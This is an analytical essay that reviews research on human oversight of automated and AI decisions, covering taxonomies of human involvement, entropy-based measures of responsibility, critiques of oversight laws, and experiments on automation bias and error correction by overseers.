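In Baum and Laux's taxonomy, a loan officer who clicks "approve" on every letter has the same role as one who works out the terms of each loan with the customer, because in both cases no letter goes out without the officer. Some researchers want finer distinctions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a program's result can depend on a person's answers. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) calculates the person's share in the result as a number between 0 and 1. The earlier levels-of-automation scale also has degrees, but it ranks systems by how much the machine does rather than by what the person adds.

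### A person as an oracle

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chiodo and colleagues borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An *oracle machine* is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. The program has no access to how the oracle finds its answers. In the usual definition, given for example in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), each question counts as a single step for the program, however hard the question is.

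At a bank, the lending software is the program and the loan officer is the oracle. She may be tired, biased or wrong, but the developer can't predict her answer, since otherwise he could have programmed it. She may also answer the same question differently in the afternoon, so the model treats the time of day as part of the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also models human judgement as an oracle, but one whose answers are random, so asking twice can produce different answers.

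A program can ask a person many questions without using the answers. Chiodo and colleagues therefore count only *real queries*. A query is real if the set of outputs the program can still produce depends on the person's answer. Suppose the software asks the officer whether an applicant's income is regular. The query is real if her answer can turn a refusal into an approval, but not if the software stores the answer without using it.

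The officer may also have an emergency stop, which ends the computation without any output. Stopping doesn't count as an output under the definition, so a query that she can answer only with "go on" or "stop" is never real.

### Three types of involvement

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three types of involvement by their real queries, and illustrate them with a driver who uses a route planner:

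- *Trivial monitoring*: the program asks no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, gets one route, and can take it or ignore it.
- *Endpoint action*: the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The driver chooses from several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient".
- *Involved interaction*: the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when she is travelling, what she has to bring and who is coming along. Each question can depend on her earlier answers, and the planner may end up suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

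In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a *many-one reduction* and involved interaction to a *Turing reduction*. With the same oracle, a program can solve more problems by Turing reductions than by many-one reductions. Chiodo and colleagues infer that involved interaction makes the fullest use of a given person, and they recommend it as the type with the greatest potential for safety. This inference is weaker than the mathematics behind it because a person, unlike an abstract oracle, might get tired. They accept this, and also that a person's biases can accumulate over a long exchange.

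The mathematics also leaves out some differences that matter a great deal to people. Answering a fixed list of twenty yes-or-no questions from the route planner is almost equivalent mathematically to making a single choice at the end from 2²⁰, or about a million, routes. Only the questions are practical for a driver, because a million routes are too many to read.

The number of real queries also doesn't measure how much somebody contributes. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a program that has to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. It asks whether the first number is even. This query isn't real, because the answer rules out no possible sum. It then asks whether the second is even. This query is real, because the two answers together determine whether the sum is odd or even. The first answer was needed for this, but the query that produced it doesn't count.

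### A signature that can only approve or stop

Suppose the loan officer has to sign every letter, and can stop a letter but can't change its wording. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop, because no letter goes out without her and her role is therefore constitutive. Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor, because she only signs off results, and they equate trivial monitoring with being on the loop.

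The papers disagree because they ask different questions about her. Baum and Laux ask whether anything comes out without her, and Chiodo and colleagues ask whether she can change *which* result comes out. The answers vary independently, if we follow Chiodo and colleagues in treating an uninvited intervention like the answer to a query:

| | She can only let a letter go or stop it | She can also change the decision |
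|---|---|---|
| Letters wait for her signature | Constitutive; trivial monitoring | Constitutive; endpoint action |
| Letters go out unless she acts | Corrective; trivial monitoring | Corrective; endpoint action |

A bank needs the distinction between the rows to work out what happens when the officer is ill. The columns matter more to an applicant whom the software has wrongly refused, because an officer who can only stop the refusal can't give her the loan. The types also help in challenging companies that advertise a "human in the loop" when that person can only say yes or no.

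Stopping should perhaps count as an output in some cases. An operator who can only confirm or abort a weapon's attack is a trivial monitor on this definition, yet her answer decides whether people die. Chiodo and colleagues do call stopping a crucial safety role. The classification can also depend on a detail of the software. If the officer stops an approval and the bank then does nothing, her "no" is a stop, but if the software responds by sending a refusal, the same "no" produces a different output and the query is real.

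The same difficulty arises with the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. Chiodo and colleagues classify the driver as a trivial monitor, although the driver could brake and steer. That classification makes sense if the process is the software's driving, which ends when someone takes the wheel. If the process is the movement of the car, the driver could have changed the result.

Chiodo and colleagues don't always apply their own definition, which concerns the answers a person *could* give. In their reading of the SCHUFA case, the banks formally had an endpoint action but reverted to trivial monitoring because they followed the credit scores. But a bank could have lent to someone with a low score, so the query was real by the definition. Chiodo and colleagues object to how the banks behaved, which we can't learn from the design of the process.

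They suggest that involved interaction would have prevented the problem, because a clerk can't just say yes to a question such as what information should replace a missing credit history. Such a question would probably make her pay more attention at first, but after a few hundred applications she could have a standard answer to it too.

### Explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it

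Chiodo and colleagues think that in involved interaction, software cannot make a real query without turning part of its calculation into a question that a person can understand. If the query is whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, anyone who reads the log learns that the software was assessing the postcode. Such queries divide one large black box into several smaller ones, which makes the result easier to explain.

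However, the officer's answer changes the software's next question, which changes how she sees the case. After thirty exchanges it may be impossible to tell which answer led to a wrongful refusal, even with a complete log. If she makes only one decision at the end, we know exactly what she did, but not how the software reached its result. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the easier a process is to explain, the harder it is to assign responsibility, and vice versa.

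They argue for this trade-off informally and do not prove it as a theorem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, hold almost the opposite view about AI agents, which is that nobody can assign responsibility *without* a detailed record of the intermediate steps. They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, without that party's decisions)

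where everything else stays the same as far as possible. If a wrongful refusal had a probability of 80% with the officer's answers and 30% with neutral ones, her contribution would be 0.5. Hu and colleagues concede that nobody can observe this number directly. Investigators can only approximate it, for example by replaying the process with one step changed.

Research on AI agents gives both sides some support. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a method that reruns a single step of a failed task and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides full records of 380 agent runs, including 220 failures labeled with the agent and step at fault. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), the work on these records showed that full records and reproducible conditions make it easier to find the step at fault, although accuracy on an earlier set of failures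 had remained low.

However, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible causes. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that some failures require several events together, which a single ranking of blame can't represent. Replaying a decision is also harder with people, because an engineer can restore a program to its earlier state but the loan officer will remember the case the second time.

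The idea of a trade-off seems to confuse how long an interaction is with how well it is recorded. For an interaction of a given length, a fuller record should help with both explanation and responsibility. A longer interaction gives investigators more to read but also more to disentangle, so the trade-off is plausible as a tendency of long interactions, but calling it "unavoidable" is too strong.

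The single decision at the end also makes responsibility look clearer than it is. The log records who approved the result, but that person may be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for faults she could not see.

Courts can also assign legal responsibility without settling who caused what. Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after exposure to asbestos at several employers. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure, so that an employer with 30% of the exposure time paid 30%. The Compensation Act 2006 then allowed a worker to recover the full sum from one employer, who could seek contributions from the others. Chiodo and colleagues propose these cases as a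 model for involved interaction. If courts adopted it, victims could be compensated more easily when causes are hard to separate.

### The person's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer look at what happens over many decisions rather than at which answers are possible. They use Shannon entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. When a machine classifies cases and a person then decides what to do, her share of the causal responsibility is

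Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is the final action. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z/Y), also written H(Z|Y), is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification. Since the model assumes no random noise inside the system, the remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The general formula accounts for everything the machine has measured, inferred and selected, not just its final classification.

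Suppose a bank's fraud system raises an alert for half of the payments that reach an analyst, and she decides which ones to block. She follows the system except in 5% of cases, scattered at random over payments with and without an alert. She therefore blocks half of all payments, and H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know whether there was an alert, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z/Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

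Her share is 0.29, much more than 5%, because entropy measures how hard her decisions are to predict, not how many differ from the machine's.

With the same even split of alerts, other analysts would get the following scores:

| What the analyst does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |
| Departs from the system once in 1,000 cases, at random | 0.01 |
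| Departs from it in 5% of cases, at random | 0.29 |
| Never looks at its output; she and the system are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated | 0.68 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |

The analyst who always agrees scores 0 even if every payment needs her click to go through or be blocked. Baum and Laux would call her role constitutive, and her score means that her presence has made no difference to the pattern of decisions. The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score because her decisions don't depend on the machine's output. The measure therefore reflects how much somebody contributes but not how good the contribution is.

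The score isn't a pure measure of causation either. The analyst who always does the opposite reverses every result, yet scores 0 because we can predict her decisions perfectly from the machine's output. The analyst who never looks at that output makes every decision by herself but scores only 0.68 (assuming half of the payments are fraudulent), because she and the machine respond to the same frauds and their results usually match. Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they measure a person's *unique* contribution, meaning what we couldn't have predicted from the machine's output. But a score of 0 then can't distinguish a rubber-stamper from someone who checks every payment carefully and finds the system right. The CJEU's inference in SCHUFA had the same weakness, because it relied on banks almost always refusing low scorers.

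The model also leaves out the stakes. An analyst who overrules the system once in a thousand cases has a share of about 0.01, even if each override keeps a customer from losing her savings. The score also depends on how common alerts are. If only one payment in ten raised an alert, the analyst with 5% random departures would score 0.49 instead of 0.29 with the same habits. Banks with different alert rates therefore can't compare their analysts' scores directly.

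### Why better machines lower the score

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and has some information of her own. The operator and the machine each have a *detection sensitivity*, a measure of how well they can tell targets from non-targets.

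If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her share of responsibility falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to 0. If hers is three times the machine's, she is almost fully responsible. When both are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60%. It rises to between 60% and 80% when both are equally bad, because she gets little useful information from a poor machine. These figures assume that she and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree strongly, for example about hitting a civilian, her share can rise to 40% or 50% even when the machine is three times as sensitive as she is.

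A low share can thus result from good judgement, since a sensible operator relies on a machine that is better than she is. A regulator who required a minimum share would reward people for disagreeing with accurate systems. Douer and Meyer fear that people who contribute little will lose motivation or interfere more than they should.

They conclude that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The model supports this if the aim is to give people a major part in determining outcomes. The operator may still be useful as a safeguard if she prevents a few very bad errors.

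The model also gives the same score to an operator who has to authorise each attack and one who can only abort it, if they make the same choices. Douer and Meyer take this as a sign that the two arrangements do not always differ as much as people think. But the model leaves out time and assumes that the operator always makes a choice. If she falls asleep, a weapon that needs her authorisation will not attack, but one that she can only abort will.

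People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants classified items with the help of systems of different accuracy. Their measured share was mostly close to the theoretical one, except when less accurate participants used the accurate system. They also judged their own contribution quite accurately. To calculate such a share at a real bank, an auditor would need many decisions made under stable conditions, because learning and fatigue change the result.

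### Judging a single decision

In 2011 the bank UBS reported losses of more than $2 billion from unauthorised trading. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign when they disregard a warning and things go badly. An average share of human responsibility is no help with this question, because a single event has no distribution from which to calculate entropy.

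One alternative is to ask whether the person could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible if she had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. The analyst who always agrees with the fraud system is responsible under this test for every payment she wrongly blocks, because she could have released it, even though her average share is 0.

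Douer and Meyer instead propose two scores for a single decision. The first measures how much the person's own information, rather than the machine's, shapes the probabilities a rational person would use to decide. The second measures how reasonable the person's action was. It is 1 for the action with the highest expected value and falls quickly towards 0 for worse ones.

In the worked example, which we can imagine as a fraud alert, one case in five is fraudulent. Given the alert alone, the probability of fraud is 72%. The analyst's own evidence, taken alone, would put it at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. Her share in forming this judgement is 79%, even though the system is generally better than she is at spotting fraud. She ignores the alert, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. Her decision still gets a reasonability score of 1, because it was the best one available on the evidence.

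A large share is therefore not enough to justify blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly object that existing measures tend to blame whoever contributes most. For systems that pass only uncertain cases to a person, they ask whether a person working alone would have avoided the error. If so, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing on cases.

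The reasonability score also has a gap, because it uses the values the person attaches to each outcome. The racist admissions overseer whom Sterz and colleagues describe could get a perfect score for rejecting a good applicant, since by his values that was the best thing to do. An investigator would have to replace his values in the formula with the university's to find fault with him.

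## The view that people cannot reliably correct AI systems, and the evidence

Most accounts of oversight assume that the right person in the right position can improve an AI system's results, but sceptics think people are generally bad at noticing when a machine is wrong. They also think oversight laws can do harm by making faulty systems look safe.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that these measures protect people.

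He argues that none of them does so reliably. An agency can get around a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion is a more serious safeguard, but officials often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They frequently override recommendations to release people before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police officers, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

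Guidance on "meaningful" involvement usually sets three requirements, and Green finds problems with each. Reviewers need the authority to override the algorithm, and judges already have that authority. Reviewers must also understand the algorithm, but in several experiments explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more, even when the advice was wrong. Finally, they must weigh everything relevant, but automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the algorithm. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight than other considerations, apparently without noticing.

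The evidence on judges is ambiguous. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the law requires her to consider factors that the tool leaves out. This less easily explains why judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool for screening reports of neglect. The evidence he cites therefore supports the claim that people can't reliably correct algorithms, but not the stronger claim that they never can.

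Green's second charge is that oversight rules legitimise systems that governments shouldn't use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the tool's errors, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show it to judges if it isn't allowed to change any.

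Oversight can also shift blame onto the people expected to catch a system's errors. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but the chief chose to keep using a system with that record.

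Green adds that even perfect overseers would not make some systems acceptable. People who oppose police surveillance object to more than its errors, and good oversight would make it harder for them to argue for a ban. Experiments on human error can't refute this argument, but it applies only to systems that would be wrong to use even if they were accurate, which excludes tools such as those that detect bleeding on brain scans.

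### Proof before adoption

Green proposes that governments supervise algorithms through "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The agency first checks whether the use crosses a red line, such as violating fundamental rights. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy here if rigorous, transparent tests have found it accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

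| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the tests gave evidence that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it. It would then keep monitoring the system, for example by checking whether officials' overrides differed by race.

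Finally, the public or an elected body would review the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The proposal's advantage is that it requires evidence before anyone gets hurt. But an agency that can't prove its oversight works must leave the decision to officials alone, even though nobody has to prove that they decide well. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. Where that is true, requiring proof could preserve the worse of two imperfect arrangements, at least until someone funds the experiments needed to test the oversight.

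### A person and a machine as a new system

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object to how lawmakers combine people and algorithms, but take no position on which should make a given decision. A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm lacks some human ability adds a person who has it and expects to get the strengths of both. The paper calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers used to divide work, which set out what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

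People change when they work with a machine, so the combination can have weaknesses that neither had before. Suppose a radiologist finds 90% of tumours alone, and an AI tool also finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only one tumour in a hundred. But the radiologist may look less carefully at scans the tool has marked as clear, and after a few years she may be worse at reading scans without it.

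Crootof and colleagues also think that lawmakers often fail to decide what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors, biases, or outputs that don't fit the situation |
| Resilience | Keep things going, or stop them safely, when the system fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate |
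| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody has done something |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

Crootof and colleagues use "corrective" differently from Baum and Laux, to describe the person's purpose. A judge who has to impose every sentence can therefore have a corrective role if she is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. Baum and Laux would call her role constitutive, because no sentence can be imposed without her.

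The list includes reasons for oversight that Green's evidence about accuracy does not undermine. An official who never catches an error can still explain a refusal to the person it affects, or slow down a process that is moving too fast. These reasons do little to defend Article 14 of the AI Act, however, because the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its design, the people and the organisation around them, rather than add a person to a finished system. They cite the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The final Act is somewhat better because Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which the draft mentioned only in a recital.

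### Institutionalised distrust

A different response to the sceptics is to accept that overseers are fallible and design institutions accordingly. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) takes this idea from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let people sue the government because they don't assume that officials are competent and honest. These checks give citizens better reasons to trust officials.

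Laux applies the idea to two dangers, that overseers lack competence and that they have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles:

- Justification: whoever uses the AI system has to give reasons for it and for the way people oversee it, ideally with test results.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes it harder for one bad or biased overseer to determine the result.
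- Limited competence of institutions: no single oversight body has all the power, and other bodies can check it.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal, complain or go to court when oversight fails.
- Transparency: the public can find out how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether it is real.

Some of the principles conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but may never learn the system properly.

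Laux agrees with Green that public bodies should test oversight before relying on it, but only where there is a workable benchmark. Deaths and injuries are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to show that overseers protect fundamental rights, because people disagree about which outcomes are fair. A written report could make this disagreement look like a settled technical matter.

The six principles address bad incentives better than they address incompetence. Laux expects every applicable principle to improve incentives but is less certain about the effect on competence, which rotation could reduce. Green's main claim is about competence, and a panel of honest, rotating, publicly accountable reviewers could still fail to see that a score is wrong.

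Laux's article also contains an early version of the distinction between constitutive and corrective roles, but he drew the line differently in his later paper with Baum. In the article, "first-degree" overseers can affect the initial decision and are called constitutive, while "second-degree" overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, act afterwards and are called corrective. A loan officer with an hour to veto each letter would probably have counted as constitutive in 2023, but has a corrective role in the later paper.

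Other defenders of oversight blame poor implementation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrong or harmful outcomes, but says this is often because organisations implement oversight badly or give the person too little control. Drawing on workshops about checking AI grades, Faas and colleagues likewise describe the design of the overseer's job as an overlooked part of the problem.

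This reply is plausible, since few people could check 82 answers properly in 20 minutes. But defenders could blame any failure on the design, so they need examples of designs that work. Green accepts that better design will probably help somewhat, but points to a problem it may not remove. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

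### Experiments with people who make the decision

Psychologists studying over-reliance on automated aids, or automation bias, distinguished two kinds of mistake in the 1990s. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. A 2010 review concluded that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. These results concern cockpit aids and simple alarms, so they are better evidence about human attention than about how often people miss the errors of today's AI.

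Much of the later research is about people in constitutive roles, who receive advice and must then decide. Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, and his standard example is a judge who receives a risk score. His evidence is therefore mostly about decision-makers. Baum and Laux would not call these people overseers merely because they have the final say.

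*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment of this kind run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well as an employee or a borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other details, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

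That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of these, 460 decided without AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair ones did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

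These professionals often overrode the AI, however. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They let some of the AI's bias through, and they added bias of their own by overriding the fair models partly to suit their own preferences.

The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose added up more sums or paid back more money, but they earned nothing for being fair. Someone who used gender to predict performance could have been responding to this incentive rather than overlooking the discrimination. Real recruiters may be in a similar position, since the 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment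 is good evidence against relying on a professional's final decision to remove discrimination, but it didn't test someone who monitors a hiring system from outside and can see how many women it rejects.

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) statistically combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did no better than whichever of them was better alone.

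Synergy, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, is the most demanding of the three goals in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A combination can fall short of it and still be useful. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time, an AI system 80%, and the two together 86%. The combination is worse than the doctor alone but better than the AI alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, the same 86% would mean that the doctor made the results worse. The second case is probably more important for oversight law, since organisations tend to adopt systems that outperform their staff. It should also be more common now, because AI systems have become much more capable since June 2023.

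*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers some support for those who blame bad design. It reanalyses the studies behind the meta-analysis (74 by its count) and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants found out whether their decisions had been right. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This might be partly why Green found explanations disappointing, but the studies being compared may differ in other ways, and only experiments that vary the feedback directly could settle the question.

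### Experiments with people who check an existing result

There is less evidence on people in corrective roles. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) reports the closest recent experiment, in which 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed an existing grade. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list of which ones were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers, which should have earned an 8, or one, which should have earned a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that the grade came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system.

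Had a teacher left the 5 unchanged, her grade would have been three points off. The average distance from the right grade after review was as follows:

| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the gap for harsh grades was 22% larger with the AI label, but the label made no detectable difference for lenient grades. Teachers therefore deferred to the AI more than to a colleague, but only when its grades were too harsh.

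The size of all four numbers may be the more worrying result for oversight. The list already showed which answers were wrong, yet the teachers left about half or more of the original error in place. They did the same with a colleague's grade, so much of the problem seems to be a reluctance to move far from any existing grade. Errors would be harder to find in real grading, although teachers might also take more care with real students than in a survey about an invented one.

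Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh grades mainly to the teachers' belief in the AI's competence. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, and they gave these ratings after grading. The study found the strongest deference among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that an employer can solve the problem by choosing overseers who are good with computers.

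Participants in the 2026 drone study by Faas and colleagues also had a corrective role in the flight as a whole, but a signal marked when to take over, so they didn't have to notice the danger themselves. The experiment measured how well people choose an action under time pressure, not whether they detect errors. Participants did best when they could only accept the choice of an AI that was almost always right. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight where a person adds so little. This is a fair question about a perfect AI, which wouldn't need an overseer anyway.

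*Keeping an Eye on AI* cites 2025 work by Rieger and colleagues for the claims that overseers miss errors and introduce new ones. A person in a corrective role has an extra chance to make omission errors, because she first has to decide which cases to look at. But she can work with information about thousands of decisions, which none of these experiments gave their participants.

### How a fairly good overseer can add errors

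In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse the problem with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In oversight, the signal is an error by the AI. An overseer's performance depends on her *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and her *response bias*, which is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. If a nervous overseer and a relaxed one have the same sensitivity, the nervous one will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

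Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. An overseer checks all 1,000, catches 70% of the errors, and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct outputs.

- She corrects 14 of the 20 errors and misses 6.
- She wrongly overrides 98 of the 980 correct outputs.

Only 14 of her 112 overrides were right, which leaves 6 of the original 20 errors. If each of the 98 wrong overrides creates an error, the total rises to 104, about five times as many as before.

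The reason is that correct outputs are so much more common than errors. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, and she catches a share *h* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs, she reduces the number of errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

If 2% of outputs are wrong, *h* has to be more than 49 times *f*. An overseer who catches 70% of the errors must therefore override no more than 1.4% of the correct outputs. If the provider improves the system so that only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.14%, so a better system makes the overseer's job harder by leaving less room for wrongful overrides.

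One might think she only has to be more cautious. In the standard version of the theory, we can calculate her sensitivity, written *d′*, by converting both rates into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) ≈ 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8

This is quite respectable. But if she keeps the same sensitivity and adopts the best level of caution, she catches about two errors and creates about one, so the total falls from 20 to 19. Telling her to override less would stop her from doing damage, but she would then have almost no effect.

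Someone who creates more errors than she corrects can still reduce harm, because some errors are worse than others. In the original example she corrects 14 errors and creates 98, so she reduces harm if the ones she corrects are on average more than seven times as bad as the ones she creates. This could easily be true in a hospital, where an unnecessary second scan takes an hour and a missed haemorrhage can kill. It is less likely in hiring, where a wrong override might reject one good applicant in order to invite another.

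Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to unfair outputs. The overseer needs a standard of fairness before anyone can say which of her overrides were false alarms. Two recruiters with equal sensitivity could disagree about the same rejection if one thinks applicants with equal qualifications should have equal chances and the other thinks men and women should succeed at equal rates.

### What would have to change for oversight to help

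The most direct improvement is to give the overseer evidence that the AI doesn't have. A nurse who can ask a patient about his medication is more sensitive to certain errors than one who sees only the data the system used. Feedback might also help, because an overseer who never learns which overrides were right can't adjust her judgement. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got none, and asked for better guidance on when to override. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings can reduce how much bias people adopt from a machine. But a warning didn't stop the recruiters and bankers from following a discriminatory model, so a general warning is probably not enough by itself.

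Showing the overseer fewer correct outputs also helps. Suppose a warning system passes her only 30 of the 1,000 outputs, and 10 of those are wrong. With the same rates as before, she corrects 7 errors and creates 2, so the total falls from 20 to 15. The other 10 errors go through unseen, and the selected cases may be harder to judge than average. Even so, reviewing 30 outputs leaves far fewer errors here than reviewing all 1,000.

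Organisations could also have an override trigger a second look instead of immediately replacing the output. A false alarm would then take up time but need not cause an error. The second look has to be good, however. Suppose a second, equally able reviewer has to confirm each override, and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Together they correct about 10 errors and create about 10, which leaves 20, as many as with no oversight. Laux also thinks, for different reasons, that two people are usually too few for a group to judge better than its members. If a third such reviewer has to agree as well, the total falls to about 14. In practice colleagues tend to make similar mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

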